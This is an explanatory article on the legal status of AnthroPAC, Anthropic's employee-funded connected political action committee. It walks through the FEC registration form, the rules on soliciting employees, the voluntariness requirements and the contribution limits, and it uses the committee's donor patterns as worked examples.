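# AnthroPAC's legal form: an employee-funded connected PAC, not a super PAC

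## What Anthropic registered in April 2026

AnthroPAC is the political action committee (PAC) of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic registered it on 3 April 2026 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that registers federal political committees and publishes their reports. Anthropic's employees fund the PAC's contributions, and each may give up to $5,000 a year. Much of that money goes directly to candidates for Congress.

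Anthropic's registration form lists AnthroPAC as a "separate segregated fund", the legal name for a PAC that a company, union or association sets up and runs. These are commonly called connected PACs, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have them too. Some news outlets wrongly described AnthroPAC as a super PAC, a committee that may take unlimited sums, including from companies, but may not give anything to a candidate.

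In practice, the main difference is how much a donor can give. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in the second quarter of 2026, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). He could give AnthroPAC at most $5,000 that year.

Anthropic set up its PAC seven months before the November 2026 midterm elections. At the time, it was suing the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February after Anthropic demanded limits on military use of its technology.

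### Some vocabulary

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules on political money, defines a political committee in *PACs, Super PACs and More* as, roughly, any group that raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year to influence a federal election and has electing candidates as its major purpose. A PAC is a political committee that is neither a candidate's own nor a party's. The Center points out that "PAC" is not an official legal term, which is part of the confusion here. Super PACs, hybrid PACs and company PACs all have the word in their names but follow quite different rules about money.

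A contribution is money or anything of value that someone gives to a candidate, party or committee to influence a federal election. It covers more than checks. If a PAC buys a ticket to a candidate's fundraising dinner, the whole price of the ticket is a contribution, as the FEC's *Limits on contributions made to candidates by the SSF* explains. (SSF is the agency's abbreviation for separate segregated fund.)

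An independent expenditure is spending that calls for a candidate's election or defeat without any coordination with a candidate or party. For example, a PAC that sends a senator's reelection campaign $2,500 has made a contribution, while a PAC that buys a television ad urging people to vote for the senator, without discussing the ad with the campaign, has made an independent expenditure. A connected PAC may do both, and the law limits how much it can give the campaign but not how much it can spend on the ad. Super PACs can also run such ads, so a voter can't tell from an ad which kind of PAC bought it, but a direct gift to a candidate rules out a super PAC.

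Treasury money means the company's own funds, not what its employees give personally. Corporations generally may not make contributions in federal elections, but they may set up a fund that does, called a separate segregated fund (SSF). The company that sets up the fund is its connected organization. The FEC's *Understanding the SSF and its connected organization* describes how the fund keeps its money in a different bank account from the corporate treasury.

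As the connected organization, Anthropic may pay the costs of setting up AnthroPAC, running it and raising money for it, including legal and accounting fees. But the money AnthroPAC gives to politicians has to come from individuals.

### The form, line by line

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on FEC Form 1, the Statement of Organization, which has nine numbered lines over four pages. A company has to file the form within 10 days of establishing its PAC, which can happen when the board votes to create the fund, when someone picks its officers or when it pays its first operating expenses. If Anthropic filed on time, it established AnthroPAC no earlier than 24 March. The FEC's *Registering the SSF* adds that the deadline applies regardless of how much money, if any, the fund has raised, so the registration isn't evidence that AnthroPAC had any money yet.

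On line 1, Anthropic entered the committee's name as "Anthropic PBC Political Action Committee". According to the FEC's *Registering an SSF*, a connected PAC's official name must include the full name of its connected organization, including any "Inc." or "Corp." PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. "AnthroPAC" is the committee's short name.

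Lines 2 to 4 give the date of establishment, the committee's FEC number and whether the filing is new or an amendment. The FEC assigns the number after receiving the first form, and the committee puts it on every later report. AnthroPAC's number is C00946111.

That number is useful because a search by name can lead to the wrong committee. On 6 April, three days after Anthropic filed, John Pike registered "AnthropPAC", with an extra "p", under the number C00946376. It has nothing to do with Anthropic. Pike listed himself as treasurer and founder, and the last page of AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) includes the message "Please don't make the machines that kill us all".

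Line 5 is the one that matters most for the dispute. It lists the types of committee, each with its own box:

- Box 5(e) reads "This committee is a separate segregated fund", followed by an instruction to identify the connected organization on line 6.
- Box 5(f) is for a committee that supports or opposes more than one federal candidate and is neither a separate segregated fund nor a party committee.
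- Box 5(g) reads "This committee is an independent expenditure-only political committee (Super PAC)".
- Box 5(h) is for a hybrid PAC, which has one account for contributions and another for everything else.

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC under box 5(e), the box for a connected PAC. The form has a separate box labeled "Super PAC" two boxes below, so there is little doubt about which kind Anthropic meant to register.

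The same part of line 5 has a second box, for a lobbyist/registrant PAC. It applies to AnthroPAC because Anthropic is registered to lobby. Under the FEC's *Final rules on reporting contributions bundled by lobbyists, registrants and their PACs* (2009), a connected PAC is a lobbyist/registrant PAC if its connected organization is a current registrant under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024 and named one lobbyist. Two years later the company had seven, and it reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

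The "lobbyist/registrant PAC" label does not affect how much AnthroPAC may give. It comes from a 2007 law aimed at bundling, in which a lobbyist collects contributions from other people and either passes them on to a campaign or gets credit for raising them. Campaigns must disclose the lobbyists and lobbyist/registrant PACs that bundle more than a threshold amount for them, which was $16,000 in 2009 and rises with inflation. Contributions from the PAC's own funds do not count as bundled. The label would start to matter if AnthroPAC began collecting other people's contributions for a candidate.

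Line 6, which is for the connected organization, is enough to distinguish AnthroPAC from AnthropPAC. AnthroPAC's form lists Anthropic on that line, while Pike wrote "NONE" there on the AnthropPAC form.

Line 7 is for the person who keeps the committee's financial records, and line 9 is for its bank. Line 8 is for the treasurer, Allison Rossi, and has space for an assistant treasurer. The FEC urges committees to name an assistant because nobody else may sign reports when the treasurer is away. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* calls Rossi the treasurer of Anthropic, which may also be true, but Rossi signed Form 1 as the committee's treasurer. The signature certifies that the contents are true, correct and complete, and the signer can face penalties for a false statement. The committee must report any change to the information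 on the form within 10 days.

The form is only a declaration by the people who filed it, and the AnthropPAC episode suggests that the FEC does not screen registrations very closely. But AnthroPAC's activity since then is consistent with its registration. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page on an AI news outlet's election tracker, lists 20 top donors, all of them Anthropic employees who each gave exactly $5,000. It also lists direct gifts to dozens of members of Congress, which a super PAC could not legally have made.

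### What reporters added

Form 1 has no line for a PAC's political plans or board of directors. The public learned about AnthroPAC's from the press in April. In *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026), The Hill reported that only voluntary employee contributions would fund AnthroPAC and that a bipartisan board of directors would oversee it. The Hill expected the PAC to support candidates from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), published the same day, also describes voluntary employee contributions and donations to both parties.

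Federal law sets the $5,000 cap, as both outlets noted, and bans the use of treasury money for contributions. The bipartisan board, however, is Anthropic's own choice. A company may control its connected PAC without bylaws, and if it adopts them, it has to file them with the FEC only when the agency requests them. An outsider therefore can't confirm from Form 1 that the board exists or who sits on it.

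The promise to give to both parties is easier to check, since the PAC publicly reports its contributions. The Hill found a handful of Trump-aligned figures who doubted the promise on the day of the launch, citing the company's poor relations with the administration and its past donations to Democrats. By 1 December 2026, Transformer's list of recipients included many members of each party.

The Washington Examiner correctly told its readers that the new committee was not a super PAC, but it wrongly gave the cap as $5,000 per candidate.

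### Four vehicles for political money

The FEC puts connected PACs, such as company and union funds, in their own category. It classes super PACs and hybrid PACs as "nonconnected committees", a category for groups that are not a candidate's committee, a party or a separate segregated fund.

A hybrid PAC comes closest to combining the two models. It keeps two bank accounts. The first is subject to the ordinary contribution limits and source bans, and the PAC may use it to give to candidates. The second may take unlimited sums, including from companies, for independent expenditures and certain other election spending. The FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs* describes this arrangement, and its *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* confirms that money from the second account may not go to candidates.

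The fourth vehicle is a 501(c)(4) organization, a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit rather than a PAC, named after a section of the tax code. It may spend money on elections as long as that is not its primary purpose, and it generally doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public. It may also give to a super PAC, in which case the nonprofit appears in the super PAC's reports but the original donors don't. The Campaign Legal Center strongly objects to this practice. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of treasury money to Public First Action, which Anthropic describes as a bipartisan 501(c)(4) and which is legally distinct from the super PAC that received Amodei's $1 million. AnthroPAC could not have accepted any of that $20 million for its gifts to candidates.

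Neither connected PACs nor super PACs may take contributions from foreign nationals or federal contractors, a restriction the table leaves out.

| Vehicle | Who may fund it | Cap on gifts to it | May it give to federal candidates? | Does the public see donors' names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected PAC (AnthroPAC) | Individuals, chiefly the company's own people; treasury money for running costs only | $5,000 per person per year | Yes, within limits | Yes, except for small donors |
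| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other PACs | None | No | Yes, except for small donors |
| Hybrid PAC | Individuals and other PACs; companies and unions through the unlimited account only | $5,000 per person per year for the limited account, none for the other | Yes, from the limited account only | Yes, except for small donors |
| 501(c)(4) organization | Individuals, companies, unions | None | Not if it is a corporation | Generally no |

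## Why a company's PAC cannot spend the company's money

Section 30118 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations*, lets Anthropic pay AnthroPAC's overhead but not fund its contributions to candidates.

Federal law prohibits a corporation from making a contribution in connection with a federal election, including primaries and nominating conventions. The ban covers loans and services as well as money. An officer or director may not consent to an illegal contribution, and a candidate or committee may not knowingly accept one.

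The law then lists three activities that don't count as contributions. A company may discuss politics with its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families. It may run nonpartisan voter registration drives aimed at the same people. And it may pay for "the establishment, administration, and solicitation of contributions to a separate segregated fund" that it uses for political purposes. AnthroPAC exists under that third exception.

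Gifts to the fund must be voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, the fund may not make contributions with money obtained through threats, fees that people must pay to keep their jobs, or money from "any commercial transaction", which would include customers' payments to Anthropic for Claude.

### How the exception arose

In the Tillman Act of 1907, Congress banned corporations from giving money in connection with federal elections, 64 years before it wrote the exception for funds like AnthroPAC. Corporate money had become a national issue in the 1904 presidential campaign, and President Theodore Roosevelt had then pressed Congress for an outright ban. A 1925 law extended the ban to "anything of value" and made it a crime to receive such a contribution as well as to make one. The Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Federal Election Commission v. Beaumont* (2003).

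The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 extended the ban to unions until the end of the war. Its supporters wanted to reduce the influence of union money on elections and thought it unfair for union leaders to give general funds to a party that some members opposed. That same year, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions, set up its Political Action Committee. Union treasuries paid for the committee at first, but from mid-1944 it ran mostly on $1 contributions from individual members, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Pipefitters v. United States* (1972).

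Congress made the ban on union contributions permanent in 1947. It also extended the ban, for both companies and unions, to "expenditures", a word meant to cover political spending that did not go through a candidate. Robert Taft, the bill's Senate sponsor, explained during the debate that the ban did not cover voluntary money. Unions could organize something like the CIO's committee as long as members knew what they were contributing to and the union kept their dues out of it. Taft saw a company's use of its stockholders' money the same way. The idea of a separate fund therefore existed in the 1940s, but it rested on Taft's explanation rather than the text of the law.

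The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 wrote the idea into law through an amendment that organized labor drafted and Representative Orval Hansen offered. The business professor Edwin Epstein wrote in *The Business PAC Phenomenon* (1979) that the AFL-CIO, which by then included the CIO, wanted protection in case the Supreme Court agreed with an appeals court ruling against a St. Louis pipefitters' union over its political fund. Labor officials knew that their wording would also let companies set up PACs, but few thought companies would bother.

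The 1971 act also expressly allowed a union or company to pay the overhead of a voluntary fund with treasury money. Until then, a court could have read the law as prohibiting even that use of the treasury.

The Supreme Court decided the pipefitters' case in 1972. The union had collected well over $1 million for its fund, and about $150,000 of that had gone to federal candidates. Members at first paid $1 for each day they worked, and nonmembers on the same jobs paid $2. Union agents collected the money at job sites on union time, and a union officer had complete control over the spending. The trial judge told jurors to decide whether the fund really belonged to the union, and they convicted the union and three of its officers.

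The Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the jury should instead have considered whether the payments were in effect dues. A political fund had to be separate only in the sense that its money was kept strictly apart from union dues. Union officials could run the fund and ask for contributions, as long as they made the political purpose plain and let people refuse without reprisal. The 1971 act treats companies and unions alike on this point, so a company may also control its fund.

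Many government contractors still held back from forming PACs. Another part of the law prohibits federal contractors from making contributions, and the advocacy group Common Cause had sued one contractor, TRW, over whether contractors could have PACs at all. Unions shared the worry because some of them held federal job-training contracts. At their urging, Congress made clear in 1974 that contractors could run separate segregated funds, so an AI company with a Pentagon contract may have a connected PAC. The ban on contractors' own contributions remains, and the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2018) notes that a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015.

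In 1975 the Sun Oil Company asked the newly created FEC to approve its plans for a fund called SunPAC. The FEC's draft answer would have let Sun Oil spend treasury money on soliciting its stockholders but nobody else. In the White House, Dick Cheney passed the draft to a colleague and warned that it "could have a major impact" (Cheney 1975, *Presidential Handwriting, 10/14/1975*).

The FEC's final opinion, *AO 1975-23* (1975), was more favorable to the company. According to Epstein, the commissioners ruled four to two that Sun Oil could pay SunPAC's costs from its treasury, solicit employees as well as stockholders, and set up several PACs, each with its own contribution limits.

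The FEC's two dissenters, Thomas Harris and Robert Tiernan, argued that loose rules on solicitation would undermine the ban, because anyone who asks for political money has to explain which candidates it will support and why. If a company could spend treasury money on soliciting anyone, it could buy a full-page newspaper ad that praised its favorite candidates and ended with a request for contributions. Nobody was proposing to go that far, but the example shows why the law restricts whom a company may ask for money as well as what it may give.

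More than 150 companies set up PACs in the six months after the opinion. Labor unions went back to Congress, which in 1976 limited whom companies could solicit, mainly to their stockholders and their executive and administrative staff. Congress also made all of a company's PACs share one set of contribution limits, but it still let companies pay their PACs' overhead.

Corporate PACs kept multiplying, contrary to the expectation that companies would ignore the 1971 exception. The D.C. Circuit's *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Federal Election Commission* (1982) reports the plaintiffs' count of 139 corporate PACs in 1975 and 1,204 in 1980. Union PACs grew only from 226 to 297 over the same period, and by 1980 corporate PACs were raising more than union PACs, $34 million to $26 million.

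### Why the courts have kept the ban

In 1976 the National Right to Work Committee, a nonprofit corporation, asked about 267,000 people to contribute to its political fund. The law let it solicit only its members, and the FEC concluded that these people weren't members. In 1982 a unanimous Supreme Court sided with the FEC.

The Court gave two reasons for treating corporations differently from individuals. The first was the risk of corruption. The law gives corporations special advantages that help them build up wealth, and Congress may stop them from turning that wealth into political "war chests" that leave legislators in their debt. The second was fairness to people who invest in a company, who should not end up financing a candidate they oppose.

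That case concerned solicitation. The Court addressed the ban on contributions in *Beaumont*, where North Carolina Right to Life, an anti-abortion nonprofit, argued that the ban should not apply to advocacy groups. The Court upheld the ban by seven votes to two, for the further reason that donors could use a corporation as a conduit to get around the limits on their own contributions. For example, if companies could contribute, a founder who had already given a senator the legal maximum could send the senator more money through the company.

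North Carolina Right to Life also objected that the law banned its contributions completely when a limit would have been enough. The Court replied that the ban was not complete, because the group could give through a PAC and already had one. So the exception that allows AnthroPAC to exist also helps keep the ban constitutional.

The justices disagreed about how strictly to review the ban. The majority applied a fairly lenient test, reasoning that giving money to a candidate is a less direct form of speech than spending it on one's own message. Clarence Thomas, joined by Antonin Scalia, would have applied the strictest test and struck the ban down.

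The difference between giving and spending became much more important in 2010, when *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed companies to pay for independent expenditures but left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. The 2026 text of the U.S. Code still prohibits both, because Congress never rewrote the part that the Court made unenforceable.

*Citizens United* weakened some of the reasoning behind the ban by overruling *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce*, an earlier Supreme Court case that *Beaumont* quotes at length on the unfair political advantage that corporate wealth can buy. The concerns about corruption and about donors evading the contribution limits remain stronger justifications, since they apply most strongly to money given directly to a candidate.

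An obvious objection is that a connected PAC is effectively the company itself. AnthroPAC carries Anthropic's name, and the law lets Anthropic pay the PAC's running costs and choose who receives its contributions. A senator who receives a check from AnthroPAC will reasonably think of the money as Anthropic's.

The Supreme Court replied in *Austin* that people who give to a separate segregated fund know it will use their money only for politics, so the fund's size reflects how much its donors support the company's political views, while a company's treasury reflects how well its products sell. Anthropic could therefore become ten times richer without AnthroPAC having any more to give, unless more employees decided to contribute.

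I find no contradiction between the two positions.

The reply explains where the money comes from but does not address the objection, which is about who directs it. *Beaumont* more or less concedes that objection, since it describes a PAC as a way for corporations to take part in politics and accepts that the sponsoring company may control it completely. The law prevents the use of the company's wealth but does not hide the company's influence.

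The overhead is harder to defend on these grounds because it comes out of the company's wealth. In the *Machinists* case, a union and several individuals, some of them shareholders, argued that company-paid overhead forces shareholders to support politics they may dislike. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in 1982, at least for publicly held companies, because nobody has to own shares and an unhappy shareholder can sell. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. A minority owner of a closely held company may have no ready buyer and may depend on the dividends, so selling may not be a realistic option.

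### What Anthropic may pay for

The FEC's regulation, *Separate segregated funds* in the eCFR, repeats the statute's exception for overhead. For Anthropic, that covers AnthroPAC's staff time, legal costs and fundraising costs. Because a company may control its fund, Anthropic's executives could lawfully pick every candidate AnthroPAC supports. They could instead let donors choose, though nothing requires this. A fund may make people members once they give a certain amount and let only members choose the candidates.

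The main restriction is that a company may not use overhead payments to exchange treasury money for contributions.

If Anthropic transferred $1 million from its treasury to AnthroPAC for contributions to candidates, the transfer would be illegal. AnthroPAC would also break the law if it knowingly accepted the money, as would any Anthropic officer or director who consented to the transfer.

Anthropic could not fund AnthroPAC by giving 200 employees a $5,000 bonus each to cover their contributions, because the regulation prohibits a company from repaying contributors through bonuses, expense accounts or any other compensation. Such repayment was once common. Financial History (2017) describes how executives arranged special bonuses for top managers, who understood that they should donate the money to the company's preferred candidate.

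Anthropic could spend as much on AnthroPAC's lawyers and fundraising staff as the work costs, even $1 million. If AnthroPAC paid one of those bills from its own account, Anthropic could reimburse the PAC within 30 days.

A company can also employ its PAC's treasurer. If Anthropic pays a salary to Allison Rossi, AnthroPAC's treasurer, the hours she spends on the PAC's books and reports are part of the cost of running it. But if Anthropic assigned a salaried employee to work on a senator's campaign, the employee's time would generally be an illegal gift to the senator, because the ban on contributions covers services. The Code of Federal Regulations also prohibits companies from "facilitating" other people's contributions to candidates, for example by ordering staff to organize a candidate's fundraiser at the company's expense.

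A company-paid fundraising event is the least clear-cut of the three. Anthropic may pay for a party to raise money for AnthroPAC, or hold a raffle if state law allows it and the prize isn't disproportionately valuable. But if the party is expensive enough, the company is in effect supplying the contributions itself, as when an employee gives $100 and gets a $100 dinner in return.

The eCFR therefore describes a "reasonable practice" for entertainment and raffles, in which the fund repays the company for any costs above one-third of the money raised. If a party cost Anthropic $16,000 and raised $30,000, one-third of the money raised would be $10,000, so AnthroPAC would repay $6,000 and keep $24,000.

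AnthroPAC's accounts look like those of a PAC whose company pays the overhead, because nearly all the money it spent went to contributions, leaving almost nothing for salaries, lawyers or software. AnthroPAC had spent $321,669 by 14 October 2026, according to Transformer, whose lists of its gifts to candidates and other committees add up to $321,750. The $81 excess may be a matter of timing, because the list of candidates runs to 1 December.

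The amount Anthropic spends to run AnthroPAC is not public. Companies don't have to report these costs, because the law does not count them as contributions.

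## Which employees may be asked to give, and what makes a gift voluntary

Anthropic may spend its own money on raising funds for AnthroPAC, but federal law limits whom it may ask. The people it may ask at any time are called its restricted class. Although employees fund AnthroPAC, employment isn't the legal test for belonging to this class, which excludes some employees and includes some people who have never worked for Anthropic.

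### The restricted class

The eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity* defines a corporation's restricted class as its stockholders, its executive or administrative personnel, and the families of both. The class also includes the executive and administrative personnel of subsidiaries and their families. "Family" here means people living in the same household, according to the FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation*.

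"Executive or administrative personnel" covers far more people than executives. It includes employees who are paid a salary rather than an hourly wage and whose jobs involve policymaking, managerial, professional or supervisory responsibilities. The regulation gives lawyers and engineers as examples of professionals. Covington's *Communicating with the Restricted Class* (2016), a law firm's guide, warns that some companies ignore job responsibilities and assume they may ask any salaried employee for contributions.

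| Person | May Anthropic ask at any time? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried engineer or lawyer | Yes | Professional duties |
| Salaried manager | Yes, except low-level supervisors of hourly staff | Managerial duties |
| Salaried employee with purely clerical duties | No | Fails the second test |
| Hourly employee | No | Fails the first test |
| Contractor outside Anthropic's payroll tax withholding | No | Not an employee |
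| Former employee | No | No longer on the staff |
| Anyone above who owns shares with full rights | Yes | Stockholder |
| Foreign national without a green card | No, whatever their job or shares | Separate ban |

Most of Anthropic's technical staff should pass both tests. The regulation doesn't mention AI researchers, but their work is professional in any ordinary sense. In doubtful cases, companies may use federal overtime law as a guide.

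It is less clear which employees on the business side Anthropic may ask to give. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a list of political gifts by the company's employees, includes recruiters, accounting staff and account executives among AnthroPAC's donors. Account executives are salespeople, and whether Anthropic may ask one for money depends on that person's duties, not on the word "executive" in the job title.

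Anthropic may also ask employees who are stockholders to give. The regulation counts someone as a stockholder only if they have a vested interest in the stock, can direct how it is voted (if it carries votes) and have the right to receive dividends. Unexercised options only give an employee the right to buy stock, so options alone shouldn't be enough. If an hourly employee exercises the options and gets shares that meet these conditions, Anthropic may ask that employee for money as often as it asks its chief executive.

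Anthropic filed to go public in autumn 2026. A stock market listing would not change the definition of a stockholder, but far more people could meet it. Someone with no other connection to Anthropic could buy a share through a broker and join the restricted class, along with their household. AnthroPAC could then lawfully raise money from outside investors, so remaining employee-funded would be its own choice.

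### What counts as asking

A company's message can be a solicitation even if it doesn't mention money. The FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025), a set of training materials, counts a message as a solicitation if it explains how to give to the PAC or encourages support for it. In its example, a company called Raymond praised its employees' participation and described its PAC as a way "we can make the voice of business people and our industry heard". That was a solicitation, so Raymond could send it only to people it was allowed to ask for contributions.

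A message can announce the PAC's existence, give its fundraising totals or list the candidates it supports without being a solicitation, as long as it doesn't encourage anyone to support the PAC. So Anthropic could post AnthroPAC's list of recipients where all employees would see it. If the post included a donation link, Anthropic would need to restrict access to the link, for example with a password.

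The rules on accepting money are looser than the rules on asking for it. AnthroPAC may accept an otherwise lawful gift from someone outside the restricted class, such as an hourly employee, if nobody solicited it. But the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* explains that AnthroPAC may not tell such people that unsolicited gifts are welcome. The regulation does not treat an accidental solicitation as a violation if the company made its best efforts to follow the rules and corrects the mistake promptly.

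### The twice-yearly mailing

Anthropic may also ask its other employees, but only twice a year and only by letters mailed to their homes. It must first appoint a custodian, such as a bank, to receive the money.

The custodian's main job is to keep the company from learning who refused. It may not identify employees who gave nothing, made a single gift of $50 or less, or made several gifts totaling $200 or less in the year. If an hourly employee mails back $40, the custodian may include that gift in the number of contributions it reports to Anthropic but may not reveal the employee's name. If the employee sends $60 instead, the custodian must give AnthroPAC the name for its records.

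The FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class* adds that a company may not collect these gifts through payroll deduction. Salaried professionals do not have this anonymity. If Anthropic asks an engineer for money, the rules do not stop it from finding out whether the engineer gave.

### Employees without a green card

AI companies recruit many researchers from abroad, and some of them cannot legally give to AnthroPAC. Federal law bans contributions by foreign nationals, which for individuals means people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. The ban covers an engineer on a temporary work visa but not one with a green card.

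The eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals* also bars anyone from knowingly soliciting or accepting such a gift. "Knowingly" includes failing to make a reasonable inquiry when the facts call for one. An employer that sponsors an engineer's visa would find it hard to claim it didn't know, so Anthropic can't safely send the same appeal to every salaried engineer.

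Foreign nationals also may not take part in the PAC's decisions, including which candidates get money, how the committee is managed and who runs it. A noncitizen Anthropic executive without permanent residence could not sit on AnthroPAC's board or help pick its members.

The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) describes two cases that show how broadly this rule applies. In the first, the directors of a foreign company's US subsidiary set up a "contribution committee" with $50,000 of corporate money. Four of the five directors were foreign nationals. The directors made the fifth the committee's only member, but its gifts to state and local candidates were still illegal because the foreign directors had helped decide to create and fund it. The company and those directors paid a civil penalty.

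In the second case, Extendicare, the FEC did let the US subsidiary establish a PAC, even though only one of its three directors was a citizen, because a committee made up entirely of citizens and permanent residents would oversee the PAC's operations. A company with foreign directors can therefore have a PAC, but it has to keep them out of the PAC's management.

Visa holders may still volunteer. In a 2014 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about planned activity, the FEC let a foreign national help a PAC with graphics and website design. A researcher on a visa could do the same for AnthroPAC in their own time, without pay. They may also spend money promoting their views on AI regulation, as long as they don't call for a candidate's election or defeat.

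### The voluntariness rules

Everyone else may give, but the gift has to be voluntary. The law's ban on coerced money covers physical force, job discrimination and financial reprisals, whether threatened or carried out. Its ban on compulsory fees applies even if employees can ask for a refund. The regulation also governs how a company asks:

- Anyone who asks an employee to give must explain the PAC's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal. A written request must contain both notices.
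- The company may suggest an amount, but it must explain that this is only a suggestion, that the employee may give more or less, and that it will not favor or disadvantage anyone over the amount or over a refusal.

A PAC can be fined for leaving out the notices. An Arizona union used a payroll form that "suggested" a "voluntary" contribution of 0.75% of weekly pay but never explained that members could give more or less. *FEC Fines PAC $21,000 for Coercive Solicitations and Lack of Disclaimers* (2017), an article from the law firm Wiley, reports that the union's PAC paid a $21,000 penalty and notes that the same analysis applies to companies.

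### Payroll deduction and the $416 pattern

A company may collect gifts to its PAC through payroll deduction, but only from members of the restricted class. Each employee must authorize the deduction in advance, which they can do electronically, and may cancel it at any time. According to the FEC's *Payroll deduction*, the company may not deduct money automatically and leave employees to ask for it back.

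An engineer at Anthropic who wants to give about $5,000 over a full year, the most the law allows, could authorize a deduction of $208 from each paycheck. With two paydays a month, the deductions would total $4,992 after 24 paydays. As the PAC's "collecting agent," Anthropic would have to forward each deduction within 10 days because it is over $50.

AnthroPAC's donor figures fit this pattern closely. By mid-October 2026, Transformer listed 24 employees, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, with five entries each, totaling $2,080 per person. That is $416 an entry, or two deductions of $208. Another five donors had given $1,872 in five entries, which equals nine deductions of $208, possibly because they signed up one payday late.

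The smaller donors' entries fit too. Seven people each had four entries totaling $800, and 18 each had three entries totaling $300. A PAC has to list a donor by name only once the person's gifts for the year exceed $200. Someone giving $200 a month would first appear in the second month, and someone giving $100 a month in the third. If all of these donors started in May, the first group would have four entries each by the end of September and the second group three, which matches the counts above.

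This is strong circumstantial evidence of payroll deduction, though not confirmation. The FEC's *Payroll deductions* explains that a PAC may report a donor's deductions as one lump sum for each reporting period, as long as it gives the amount and frequency of each deduction in a description field. Transformer's list leaves out that field. Employees could have set up identical monthly payments from their own bank accounts, but it seems unlikely that so many would have chosen $416.

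Even so, regular installments make up less than half of the money. Fifty-one employees, including the co-founders Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, had each given $5,000, nearly all in a single payment. These 51 employees gave $255,000 of the $360,074 that Transformer attributes to named employees. A donor who started paying $416 a month in May would give only $3,328 by the end of the year.

### Matching gifts to charity

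A company may not repay employees for their PAC contributions, but it may match those contributions with donations to charity. If Anthropic offered a match, an engineer who gave AnthroPAC $1,000 could choose a food bank to receive $1,000 from Anthropic's treasury. The FEC approved a railroad company's match in *AO 2015-02* (2015), even though the charity was Canadian. It treated the donation as a cost of soliciting contributions, which a company may pay as long as the employee gets no tangible benefit in return.

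Commissioners McDonald and Thomas rejected this reasoning in *Dissenting Opinion, Advisory Opinion 1994-7* (1994), arguing that the right to choose where the company's donation goes is itself "indirect compensation", which the regulation prohibits. They have a point, because an engineer who was going to give the food bank $1,000 anyway could give it to AnthroPAC instead and let Anthropic pay the food bank. The food bank would be no worse off, and the engineer would have made a political contribution at no extra cost.

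The FEC has since become more permissive. Wal-Mart matched each dollar an employee gave to its PAC with two dollars to a charity that helped Wal-Mart employees in financial difficulty. That comes close to benefiting the donors themselves, but the FEC dismissed a complaint about the program (Burns and Kenny, 2016, *FEC Approves Two to One Charitable Matching Program*).

### When a manager asks

The regulation does not prohibit a manager from asking a subordinate to give to the company's PAC. The manager must mention the PAC's political purpose and the right to refuse, and must not threaten or punish anyone. But an employee may feel threatened even if the manager makes no threat, because the manager decides on their promotions.

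The FEC considered this problem in a case about Murray Energy, a large Ohio coal company. According to a *Statement of Reasons* from the three commissioners who wanted to investigate, its chief executive, Robert Murray, personally asked employees to give to the company's PAC and to his favored candidates. One former employee alleged that she might have lost her job for not contributing. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* recommended investigating whether the company had coerced its employees.

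The commissioners split three to three, and an investigation needs four votes, so the case ended there. The three who voted no wanted "demonstrable, objective evidence of threats or reprisals". Lenhard (2016), in *Coercing Contributions at Work*, lists conduct that did not meet their standard:

- asking employees for a show of hands on who was contributing
- telling them that the response had been "poor" and that losing the election would cost them their jobs
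- telling them that the boss felt "insulted" by every salaried employee who didn't give
- sending repeated requests to those who had not given the first time

Lenhard, a campaign finance lawyer, concluded that the standard notices can work as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in all but the most extreme cases. Lenhard also understood the three commissioners to believe that the FEC's rules don't protect employees from being coerced to give directly to a candidate. That view is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which lists coercing such gifts as an example of illegal corporate fundraising. Some state laws offer more protection, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases.

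A gift can be legally voluntary even if the donor felt considerable pressure to make it. AnthroPAC's donor list doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic felt pressured, because it doesn't record why people gave. At least 26 of the 51 people who gave AnthroPAC $5,000 also gave directly to congressional candidates, often $7,000 to a single campaign. These donors look more like people with strong political interests than people afraid of a manager. The list has no similar evidence about the employees giving $100 a month.

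## The $5,000 limits on money coming in and going out

The 51 employees who gave AnthroPAC $5,000 each gave the most that one person legally can give it in a calendar year. AnthroPAC's own contributions to a candidate are limited per election instead of per year. That limit should have been $3,500 for most of 2026, and it rises to $5,000 once a PAC has been registered for six months and meets two other tests. The two limits are easy to confuse because both can be $5,000.

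Employees give to the PAC, which then chooses the candidates, but the Washington Examiner mistakenly described the cap on employees' gifts as $5,000 per candidate for the 2026 election cycle. If the cap applied per candidate, one employee could have given $5,000 for each of the 81 candidates AnthroPAC supported, or $405,000 in all. That is slightly more than the $403,937 AnthroPAC had raised from all its donors by mid-October, according to Transformer.

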